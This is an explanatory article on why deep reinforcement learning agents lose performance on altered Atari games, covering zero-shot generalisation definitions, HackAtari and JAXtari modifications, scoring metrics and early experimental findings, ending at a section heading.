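# Why deep reinforcement learning agents fail on altered tasks, and how they compare with people

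## What does it mean for an agent to adapt zero-shot?

In reinforcement learning, zero-shot adaptation is the ability of a trained agent to perform well on a changed version of its task without further training on that version. Much of the literature calls this zero-shot generalisation. Researchers study it because deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error, has produced agents that outscore people on Atari 2600 games, the field's standard test, but often do badly after a small change to the game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that this happens even when the change leaves the game equally easy for people or makes it easier.

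### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and an opponent controls the left, and each moves up and down to return a ball. At each step the agent receives the screen image and chooses an action such as "up" or "down". Its reward is 1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the ball gets past its own paddle, and 0 at every other step. One whole game is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

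During training, most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Test scores on Atari are normally the undiscounted sum of rewards.

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, so no table could list an action for every screen. A "deep" agent instead computes the action by passing the pixels through several layers of weighted sums, which produce one number per action. Training changes the weights. The network also produces outputs for screens unlike any in training, but the training procedure does not check those outputs.

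Three families of agent recur in the experiments. The oldest is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which in 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, introduced. It learns action values: Q(s, a) is the discounted return to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value. After a move that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, training shifts Q(s, a) towards the target

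r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Learning of this kind tends to be unstable with a neural network, and DQN steadies it with two devices. One is a replay memory of the last million frames, from which the algorithm draws random samples. The other is a second copy of the network, refreshed only at intervals, which supplies the targets.

Several later agents keep this core. One of them, Rainbow, combines several earlier improvements.

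Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that turned out better than expected. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) keep each update small by using an objective that offers no further gain once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its old value.

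*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. The copies lag a few updates behind the learner, so a correction called V-trace reweights their experience. The larger of the two IMPALA networks has 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image), compared with three in DQN. IMPALA was the only agent in the tests by Blüml and colleagues that did not use the DQN network design, so its results reflect a different network as well as a different algorithm.

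### A family of tasks

Testing whether an agent copes with a changed task requires a way to describe the task and its changed versions together. The standard description of a single task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution of starting states. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended this with an idea from earlier work, the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a set of contexts and a probability distribution over them. One context is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed throughout. The context can affect the rewards, transitions, starting state and what appears on the screen. Only the set of actions has to be the same in all versions.

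In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the context is the seed, a number that determines each level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed seeds for 25 million steps and then test it on the full range of seeds. In Pong, a context might specify the colours of the paddles and how the opponent moves. Blüml and colleagues made a version in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball travels towards the agent, which is another context in the same family. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes the contextual process as the framework that most work on zero-shot generalisation still uses.

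An agent may or may not receive the context as an input. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes π(s) for a policy that receives only the state and adds c to the inputs of one that also receives the context. For example, a robot with a sensor for the weight of its load receives the context. An agent that plays from the screen alone has no such input. It may see that the context differs in the first frame, as with new colours, or only during play, as with an opponent's new habits.

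Researchers then choose a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Let R(π, C) be the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in a set C. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C-train) − R(π, C-test).

In an invented game, a chicken crosses a road and earns one point per crossing. Agents train on four traffic patterns and are tested on two others. The first agent scores 32, 28, 31 and 29 in training and 12 and 8 in the test.

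| Policy | Mean training return | Mean test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Second agent | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Random button presses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The random player has the smallest gap but plays the worst. Which of the two trained agents is better depends on the purpose. The first has the higher test return, but Kirk and colleagues point out that someone who must deploy an agent in yet another setting may prefer the second, because its performance is less likely to fall far below its training level. They recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

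The gap is also misleading when the test contexts are easier than the training ones. Suppose the test road has no cars, and anyone who holds the joystick forward makes 40 crossings. An agent that scores 30 in training and 30 on the empty road has a gap of zero but is still playing badly. Tests on simplified games therefore need an outside standard, such as the score a competent player would get.

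### What a zero-shot test allows

Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the agent may train only on the training contexts and gets no data from the test contexts beforehand. Its performance is measured by the expected return within a single episode. The definition rules out fine-tuning, which continues to adjust the agent's weights on the new task.

An agent that adapts zero-shot can still use memory. Its policy may take the whole history of the current episode as input, for instance through a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Its behaviour can then change during the episode while its weights stay frozen, and in that sense a frozen policy can adapt. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) built such an agent in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and they stress that it has "only one chance to get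 it right". One network condenses the moves made so far into a short code, which amounts to an estimate of a hidden property such as gravity or the mass of a robot's torso, and the policy receives the code along with the current state. The code is zero at the start of a test episode and changes as the agent gains experience.

The original DQN has very little of this kind of memory. Its input is a stack of four frames, taken from every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so the stack covers roughly a quarter of a second. That is long enough to show which way a ball is moving but too short to show that the opponent has behaved oddly for the last minute.

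### Inside and outside the training distribution

Zero-shot tests differ greatly in how far they depart from training. In Procgen, the 200 training levels are a random sample of the levels used in the test, so training and test contexts come from the same distribution. When engineers train a robot in simulation and then run it in the real world, the training and test contexts come from different distributions.

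A designer who controls each setting separately can draw finer distinctions. Suppose the road-crossing agent trained with car speeds from 1 to 5 and with four to eight lanes. A speed of 3.5 that never came up in training requires interpolation, and a speed of 8 requires extrapolation. If fast cars appeared only on narrow roads in training, then fast cars on a wide road are a new combination of familiar values, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) reports interpolation and extrapolation separately, using a different set of test contexts for each and no weight updates on either.

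A test context can also count as new even though the agent could have reached it during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a small grid of four rooms in which the agent must walk to a goal. If the test changes only the agent's starting square, the agent could have walked onto that square during training, but if the test uses a doorway arrangement absent from training, the agent could not have reached it by exploring.

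An agent trained on one unaltered Atari game has seen only one value of every setting, so any alteration lies outside its training distribution. Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark with purely random level generation that trains on just one level, and they suspect this is because generalising from one level is so difficult. They also argue that generalisation is impossible without some assumption about how the contexts resemble one another, because one can always construct a family of tasks in which the training versions provide no information about the test versions. With one training context, the data contain no evidence about which features may vary, so the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the network. A poor zero-shot score may therefore reflect the training set as much as the learning algorithm.

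### Two neighbouring terms

Few-shot adaptation allows practice on the new task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) defines K-shot reinforcement learning as a setting in which the agent may use K attempts at the new task, with their rewards, to adapt before the test. Agents for this setting usually come from meta-learning, in which they train on many related tasks so that they can learn a new one quickly. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts the practice needed at a handful of episodes. Some evaluations, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, allow k unscored episodes of exploration and score only attempt k + 1. When k = 0, the first attempt is scored and the test is zero-shot. Adapting within a handful of episodes is partly an ideal, since Ndir and colleagues observe that in practice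 meta-learned agents need many thousands of interactions to solve test tasks reliably.

The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" causes more confusion, because it has become the name of a different problem. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, use it for an agent that first learns about an environment without any rewards and can then serve whatever reward function a user specifies, immediately and in that same environment. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define the setting as a family of decision processes that differ only in their rewards. One basic method estimates M(s, s⁺), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ from state s under a given policy. The value of that policy for a new reward function r is then

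V(s) = Σ M(s, s⁺) r(s⁺),

summed over all states s⁺, with no new learning. The estimate M depends on how the environment behaves, however. If cars stop moving or an opponent changes its habits, M is wrong, and the method offers no guarantee. Touati and colleagues say outright that slight changes to the environment fall outside their study.

The rules at test time differ too. Di Ventura and colleagues forbid both fine-tuning and planning, meaning a search through imagined future states. Kirk and colleagues' definition permits planning with a frozen model. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) even gives the agent a small set of states labelled with the new rewards, which Touati and colleagues would class as few-shot. From here on, "zero-shot" always refers to changed versions of a task.

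### Why the usual Atari test cannot reveal the problem

Researchers have normally trained an agent on an Atari game and reported its score on that same game, although testing on the training data counts as an error in most of machine learning. Because the training and test contexts are identical, the generalisation gap is zero whatever the agent has learned, as Kirk and colleagues note. An agent that follows the ball in Pong can earn the same score as one that relies on another cue that happens to move with the ball. Blüml and colleagues argue that testing this way has kept such reliance hidden.

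Researchers add some randomness when they test agents. Mnih and colleagues tested each agent over 30 episodes with different random starting conditions, and Blüml and colleagues followed the later convention in which the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. This randomness can reveal that an agent has merely memorised a sequence of button presses, but it leaves the colours, the layout and the opponent's rules unchanged. Training one network on many games, as Espeholt and colleagues did with the 57 Atari games, doesn't show zero-shot adaptation either if the network is tested on the same 57.

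Mnih and colleagues opened the 2015 DQN paper by writing that agents in complex surroundings must learn representations of their environment and use them "to generalize past experience to new situations". Blüml and colleagues quote the line as a claim that the field has rarely tested. In the original paper, it describes what the problem demands, and the results concern a different kind of generality. One algorithm, with the same settings throughout, learned 49 games and exceeded 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but it trained a separate network for each game. This shows that the learning method carries over from game to game. The experiments did not test whether a trained network carries over to an altered game.

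The paper contains one piece of evidence about trained networks. The researchers recorded a network's internal activity on Space Invaders screens from two hours of its own play and 30 minutes of human play, and found that the two sets of activity overlapped. They concluded that the network's representations generalise to situations that other players create. Every screen came from the ordinary game, so this is generalisation in an older sense, to new states of the same task.

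## How is a test on altered tasks built and scored?

A zero-shot test compares a frozen policy's score on the original game with its score on a variation, a deliberately altered version of that game. The meaning of a drop in score depends on what changed and on whether the variation is harder than the original.

HackAtari is a collection of such variations for the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard set of Atari test games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HackAtari* with 50 variations of 16 games. A year later, Blüml and colleagues had extended it to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The two teams overlap and work mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

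### What researchers change

| What changes | Example | Likely effect for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | All the cars in Freeway, a road-crossing game, turn black | None |
| Layout | Ms. Pac-Man has to clear a different maze | Small, though memorised routes stop working |
| Dynamics | The cars in Freeway stop | Much easier |
| Opponent | The other paddle in Pong stands still after returning the ball | Slightly easier |
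| Reward | Punching monkeys in Kangaroo costs points | Depends on whether anyone tells the player |

A change in appearance does not affect which action is right in any situation. If the cars in Freeway turn black, the player should still step forward and wait at the same moments. Some layout changes are almost as slight. In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the shields that protect the player's cannon by one or three pixels, a shift that people often fail to notice.

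Changes to the dynamics or the opponent can alter which action is best. HackAtari has versions in which the ball in Breakout drifts sideways and gravity pulls the submarine in Seaquest downwards. The player then has to choose actions based on how the game currently behaves.

Altered rewards make a poor zero-shot test for agents whose only input is the screen. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey and can punch monkeys on the way. If the rules change so that each punch loses points, a frozen policy plays exactly as before, because it doesn't receive the new reward as an input. Its new score shows only how well its existing behavior suits the new rule. In 2024 Delfosse and colleagues used altered rewards to train new agents, for example to rescue divers in Seaquest instead of shooting enemies.

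### Why make the game easier?

Suppose an agent makes 30 crossings in ordinary traffic and 10 when the cars go twice as fast. The agent may have learned badly, or the faster road may simply be harder to cross, so that even a perfect player might lose points. Most earlier tests on Atari games had this problem because they used harder versions on which people struggle too.

Blüml and colleagues therefore chose simplifications, which they define as variations on which people keep or improve their scores. They argue that anyone who crosses a busy road by watching the cars can also cross when the cars stand still, because that takes less of the same skill. If an agent that makes 30 crossings in traffic fails when the cars are still, the failure can't be due to a harder road, so the agent must have made its 30 crossings in some other way. Blüml and colleagues conclude that it relied on a shortcut,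 a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what the task depends on.

They also argue that inspecting the network can't replace altering the game. Researchers often draw importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, but an agent that tracks the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle could both produce that pattern. Researchers can distinguish between them by changing the game so that the opponent stops moving with the ball.

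The argument assumes that a game that is easier for people is also easier for a network. But people have seen stationary cars all their lives, while an agent trained on ordinary Freeway has never processed a screen with stationary cars. The agent also has to make sense of an unfamiliar input, a difficulty that human scores barely reflect. A lower score on a simplified game does show that the agent lacks an ability people have, but it takes further evidence to show that the cause is a particular shortcut rather than a general failure on unfamiliar screens.

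Training new agents on the variation itself is a useful check. Delfosse and colleagues did this in 2024 with PPO, and the new agents reached 18.1 points in Pong with the altered opponent, so a network can play that version well. Removing the enemies from Kangaroo made the game harder for PPO to learn. The new agents scored 0, even though people did much better than in the original. Random play earns nothing in that version, so an agent that starts with random moves gets no reward to learn from.

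Comparing scores also assumes that points measure the same thing in both versions of a game. An easier version may offer fewer points. In Alien, where the player destroys eggs in a maze, one modification starts the game with a single egg left, so a player can clear that level sooner but collects fewer points on the way. In Bank Heist, one variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for each robbery, so it is hard to say whether the game becomes easier or harder.

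The researchers must also judge correctly which variations are easier. Blüml and colleagues measured human scores on 15 variations, and the average score fell on two, those of Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Their broadest comparison of agents used 32 variations of 17 games. No participant played the other 17 variations, so the claim that those are no harder rests on the researchers' judgement. They acknowledge that difficulty has no common scale, which makes the size of a drop in score hard to interpret.

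*JAXtari* is a later system for altering Atari games. In the paper on it, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy so much that the comparison becomes ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and keeping simplified versions apart from harder ones.

### Built-in modes and generated levels

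The simplest source of variations is the games themselves. Atari 2600 cartridges came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, which players chose with switches on the console, and ALE offers many of them as options. In Space Invaders, some modes have moving shields or invisible invaders. Professional designers made these versions for people to play, so a researcher cannot have tailored them to make an agent fail. However, researchers are limited to the existing options. Many of these make the game harder, and one mode can change several things at once.

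The other established method is to generate levels from random seeds, as in Procgen. Researchers can generate as many levels as they want, but two random levels differ in many ways at once, so a low score doesn't show which difference mattered. Generated levels also can't show whether an agent relies on a feature that the generator never varies. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that runs to the end scores as well as one that looks for the coin.

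### Editing the console's memory

To make a specific change, such as stopping the cars, a researcher would ideally edit the game's source code, but the companies that own the Atari games have never released it. HackAtari instead edits the console's working memory (RAM) while the game runs. This memory holds only 128 bytes, and earlier researchers had worked out what many of these bytes, or cells, control. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and writing 0 into all of them turns the cars black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars travel in line.

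HackAtari can make such edits at every step or only at the start of a game, which is enough to load a different maze.

The altered opponent in Pong, which HackAtari calls the "lazy enemy", takes more work. In the ordinary game the opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are closely correlated. The variation breaks this link while the ball travels towards the agent:

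1. The researchers locate the opponent's height in memory. It appears in two cells, 21 and 50. The game recalculates cell 50 at every step and wipes out any edit, so they edit cell 21.
2. At each step HackAtari determines which way the ball is moving. The 2024 paper describes comparing the ball's current position with its previous one. The 2025 paper describes reading the cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is heading for the agent.
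3. If the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari writes the opponent's earlier height back into memory. This cancels any move the game has just made, and the paddle stays where it was.
4. Once the agent hits the ball back, HackAtari stops writing. The game's own rule takes over, and the opponent chases the ball as usual.

The ball, the agent's paddle, the colours and the scoring stay the same, so an agent that tracks the ball has nothing new to learn. The opponent also starts moving later for each return, which should make it slightly easier to beat.

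Editing memory adds almost no computing time, but it can change only what the game keeps in RAM. HackAtari can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because their positions are part of the program, which is stored in the cartridge's read-only memory. It also can't redraw the characters or write new collision rules. Delfosse and colleagues observe in the JAXtari paper that memory edits mostly switch things off, such as the appearance of new monkeys.

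HackAtari can make some changes outside the console. It can repaint the finished image in any colours, though this is slow, and replace the reward after the game has calculated it.

### Rewriting the games

JAXtari avoids the limits of memory editing by replacing the original programs. Its developers rewrote 45 Atari games by hand in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. Every rule is now in readable source code, so a researcher can change any of them. The modifications for Kangaroo include mirrored ladders, a fourth ladder on each level, and coconuts that turn into fireballs.

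A researcher can modify a game at two points. An internal modification changes the game before the software builds and compiles it. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, the researcher replaces the function that controls them with one that does nothing. A post-step modification lets the ordinary game calculate each step and then edits the result, so it would remove the monkeys by marking them as inactive after every step. HackAtari's edits at every step work in much the same way. Internal modifications suit changes to gravity, speed, artwork or collision rules, and they run faster because they become part of the compiled game. Post-step modifications suit simpler changes, such as moving an object or ending a game early.

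A rewritten game may differ from the original, so the developers checked each one in four stages. A language model compiled a specification from the documentation and the original manuals. A second model compared the code with the specification. People then checked the results and played the old and new versions side by side. Finally, the team compared how PPO agents learned in each version.

In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, the second model flagged a rule in the code that was missing from the manuals. Reversing the floes normally removes one block from the igloo, but not once the igloo is complete. A person confirmed that the original game does the same.

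Small differences in timing and collisions may remain. The developers say that even minor ones prevent a policy trained in ALE from working in JAXtari, so agents have to train again from scratch. Scores from the two systems therefore come from different agents playing slightly different games. JAXtari also leaves out the built-in modes, and some of its games, including Asterix and River Raid, have no modifications yet.

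### From raw scores to performance change

A good score is about 20 in Pong and several thousand in Kangaroo, so researchers need a common scale. The usual one is the human-normalised score:

HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's average score, R is the score of random play and H is the score of a reference human. Random play comes out at 0 and the reference human at 1.

To measure the effect of a variation, Blüml and colleagues use the performance change, and the JAXtari team adopted the same formula:

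PC = [(M-var − R-var) − (M-orig − R-orig)] / |M-orig − R-orig|

M is the player's score and R is the random-play score, each on the variation (var) or the original (orig). The variation needs its own random-play score because a change can raise or lower the score from random button presses. A result of 0 means that the player's margin over random play is unchanged, −100% means that the player does no better than random play on the variation, and +100% means that the margin has doubled.

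Retained performance expresses the same comparison as the share of the margin that survives:

RP = (M-var − R-var) / (M-orig − R-orig)

For a player that beats random play on the original, RP = 1 + PC.

In Blüml and colleagues' results for Pong, PPO scored 18 on the original and −15 against the lazy enemy:

| | Original | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| Random play | −20.62 | −20.62 |
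| PPO's margin over random play | 38.62 | 5.62 |

The performance change is (5.62 − 38.62) / 38.62, or about −85%, and the retained performance is about 15%. An agent that used to win by about 21 to 3 now loses by about 21 to 6. A percentage change in the raw score would be −183%, which has no useful meaning on a scale from −21 to 21.

With a reference human score of 14.6, PPO's human-normalised score falls from 1.10 to 0.16, again about 15% of its starting value.

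Performance change becomes unreliable when an agent barely beats random play on the original, because the formula then divides by a small number. In Bowling, for example, DQN scored 34 on the original and 41 on a variation called "top pins", where random play scored 90. For random play on the original, Blüml and colleagues report a score of 63 from their own runs but also list a published reference score of 23. DQN's performance change is −70% using 63 and about −555% using 23, even though its raw score rose. The figure of 63 may be a copying error, since it and its confidence interval match PPO's result on another version of Bowling.

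The human-normalised score has a different weakness on variations. The reference players played only the original games, so a score of 1 on a variation means that the agent earned as many points as a person earned on the original, not that it played the variation as well as a person would. In one version of Asterix, random play earns 2,063 points instead of 219, so an agent's points can go up without any improvement in its play.

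### Averaging over games and runs

An Atari 2600 game responds to the same sequence of button presses in the same way every time. Sticky actions, the random repeats of the previous action mentioned earlier, prevent this. The usual repeat probability is 0.25. Blüml and colleagues also began each game with up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing.

The JAXtari team kept the idle start but switched off sticky actions. They trained their agents for 10 million steps (40 million frames), whereas most of Blüml and colleagues' agents trained for 200 million frames. These differences are another reason not to compare the two systems' scores directly.

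Blüml and colleagues ran each agent for 30 episodes on every version of a game, ten with each of three random seeds. They summarise the results with the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 4, 16, 20, 24, 36, 40 and 220. The ordinary mean is 45, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The IQM is the mean of 16, 20, 24 and 36, which is 24.

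A bootstrap interval shows how much this figure might vary by chance. A computer draws eight scores at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their IQM. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range of the middle 95% of those IQMs is the 95% confidence interval. When the results come from many games, it resamples each game's scores separately so that every game stays represented. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended this procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) because a few very high scores can distort the average on Atari.

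Some games have several variations, so Blüml and colleagues first average the normalised scores of each game's variations. Otherwise Freeway, with four, would count four times as much as Pong. For the people in their study, they calculate an IQM for each person and then take the mean, so that everyone has equal weight.

A severe failure may not show in the IQM if it affects only a quarter of the games. It is also unclear what the intervals cover, because Blüml and colleagues describe the three seeds in one place as separately trained agents and in another as seeds for the evaluation. If the seeds only vary the test games, the intervals leave out the variation between training runs of the same algorithm.

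The JAXtari team also reports the average size of the performance change, regardless of its direction. This measures how sensitive an agent is to modifications, but a large value can reflect improvements as well as drops.

### Where the human reference scores come from

The human scores in the normalisation formula mostly come from professional game testers. For the 2015 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues had a tester practise each game for about two hours and then play around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, without sound. Blüml and colleagues call their result an "expert" human-normalised score and took their reference scores from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which also relied on professional testers.

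Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) questioned this standard in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, which introduced SABER, a common set of rules for testing Atari agents. They argued that a tester with a few hours of practice scores far below what people can achieve, so claims of superhuman play based on such scores may be wrong. They proposed comparing agents with human world records instead. They also objected to limiting the length of test games, which holds down the scores of strong players.

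The choice of human reference score can reverse the conclusion about whether an agent outperforms people. In Breakout, the tester's score is 30.5, while the human record is 864. Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent scored 391 on the original game, which gives a normalised score of 13.5 against the tester but only 0.45 against the record. World records are also biased, because each is a dedicated player's best single game, while an agent's score is an average over many games.

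This dispute does not affect the performance change, because H does not appear in its formula. Against the lazy enemy, PPO loses 85% of its margin over random play whichever human is the reference. The dispute does affect any claim that an agent is still "superhuman" on altered games, as Blüml and colleagues say of IMPALA's average. Such a claim compares the agent with testers who had limited practice and never played the altered versions.

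## What did tests on new levels and harder versions find?

Researchers documented poor zero-shot adaptation several years before HackAtari. In some experiments, they took an agent trained on the ordinary version of one familiar game and tested it on altered versions. In others, they generated thousands of levels, trained agents on some and tested them on the rest.

### Breakout with a new layout

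In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on this game and then changed the layout. They tested A3C, which, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities directly. A3C gathers experience from several copies of the game at once. One A3C agent received only the image, while another also received labels for the ball, bricks, walls and parts of the paddle.

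The researchers compared A3C with their own Schema Network, which takes a list of objects as input. It learns short rules of cause and effect, such as how the ball moves after it touches the paddle. It then plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
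| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on the standard layout, so raising the paddle does not seem to make the game harder. A3C, given only the image, still scored close to zero with the raised paddle. Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball.

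The paper gives no A3C score for the standard layout, however, so nobody can calculate how far the agent's score fell. A3C also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth as many as most of Blüml and colleagues' agents, and it may have played badly even on the standard layout. Its scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 around the average of 0.6.

In another of their experiments, both kinds of agent trained until they stopped improving, so short training is less of a concern. In this version, a brick's colour determined whether hitting it gained or lost a point. The bricks that lost a point appeared in random positions during training but filled one half of the wall in the test. An agent that had learned the colours should have aimed for the other half. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either half and averaged −3.8 points with the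 image alone and 1.6 with labels.

### The Atari games' own modes

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling published the first results on the Atari games' alternative modes and difficulty settings (*Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, 2018). They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then tested it on nine other versions of those games, averaging scores over 100 episodes in each of five runs. They also trained new agents on each of the nine versions for 50 million frames.

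| Game and change | Default agent on default version | Default agent on changed version | New agent trained on changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway: vehicles change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Hero: starts at level 10 | 9,034 | 34 | 326 |
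| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields, wider ship | 699 | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |

The last column is a rough check on difficulty. In Space Invaders with moving shields, new agents scored slightly more than agents did on the default game, so DQN can learn that version just as well. The default agent still lost almost two-thirds of its score. The version with the wider ship was also no harder for new agents, but the default agent lost 80% on it. Difficulty explains much more of the drop in Hero, where new agents also scored far below the default level.

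The results for Freeway with fast traffic are less clear. Agents trained from scratch on this version averaged only 4.8, and Farebrother and colleagues treat such scores as a theoretical upper limit for DQN. But agents that they first trained on the default version with two standard remedies for overfitting, and then trained further on the fast version, reached 25.4. The network can therefore play the fast version fairly well, and the agents trained from scratch scored low because an untrained agent rarely reaches the far side and earns a reward. The default agent scored 0.2, below even the paper's "best action" baseline of 5.0, which is apparently the score of a player that repeats one action throughout.

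The two remedies were dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. They raised the agent's score from 0.2 to 5.8 in fast traffic and from 15.8 to 20.6 with changing speeds, without any training on those versions. They also lowered its score on default Freeway to 25.9 and made it worse at Breakout with invisible bricks.

The researchers also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the two versions with fast traffic, its score rose and then fell, while it kept improving on the default game. The fast-traffic screens were just as new to the agent halfway through training, when it scored higher on them, which is evidence that unfamiliar screens alone don't explain why agents fail. Scores in the other games did not clearly rise and fall in this way.

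It is unclear how small the change was in the third Freeway version. According to the paper's main text, this version differs from the default only in the varying speed of some cars, but in the paper's list of modes it also has the extra and faster vehicles.

In Hero, the player moves through a series of mazes to rescue miners. The default agent reached level 3 and sometimes level 4, but did very badly when it started at level 5, although that level adds few new rules. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes through the early levels.

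All these agents trained on a single version of each game. Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used the same modes and difficulty settings in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, but first trained IMPALA on several of them. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) sorts the versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway by the individual settings that differ, such as whether the shields move, so that the effects of different settings can be separated.

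How widely training on many games helps an agent depends on what it learns from them. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a large image network on 10 million steps from 50 Atari games. Training it to identify objects and follow how a scene changes over time helped in a wide range of new environments, while training it on knowledge specific to each game, such as its rewards, helped only in environments similar to the original ones.

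### Small changes to Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an improved form of DQN using a single Atari game, Amidar. The player walks along a grid of lines, earning points for the first visit to each segment and avoiding five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, so that they could change one feature at a time before play began.

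Filling in a single segment in advance cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. This should barely affect a competent player, who just has one fewer of the grid's 88 segments to fill in. In the main tests, the researchers filled in one to four segments, moved the player's starting position, added a segment, shifted one enemy along its path, or removed up to four enemies. The agent did worst on the first two changes. It mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had filled in one segment.

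Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's value estimates with the reward it actually collected. In the ordinary game the errors were small, and the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the changed games the estimates were badly wrong and always too high.

The team distinguished these changes from unusual situations that can arise in the normal game. They created such situations by letting a person or another agent play the opening, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random moves. In the sample games that the paper plots, the agent survived longer and estimated its rewards more accurately in these situations than after a change that normal play could never produce.

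The scores of new agents trained on the changed versions again help to show how hard those versions are. Agents trained with segments already filled in earned 77% of the normal reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so neither change makes the game much harder to learn. But agents trained with some enemies missing earned only 14%. Fewer enemies ought to make the game easier, and Witty and colleagues do not explain the low score, so their test with missing enemies is hard to use as evidence about easier games.

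The game's design may have encouraged memorisation. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent can learn a route that works only against that timetable. When the researchers began each training game with 50 random actions, the resulting agent collected more reward in every altered condition, in some cases almost twice as much.

### Memorising mazes

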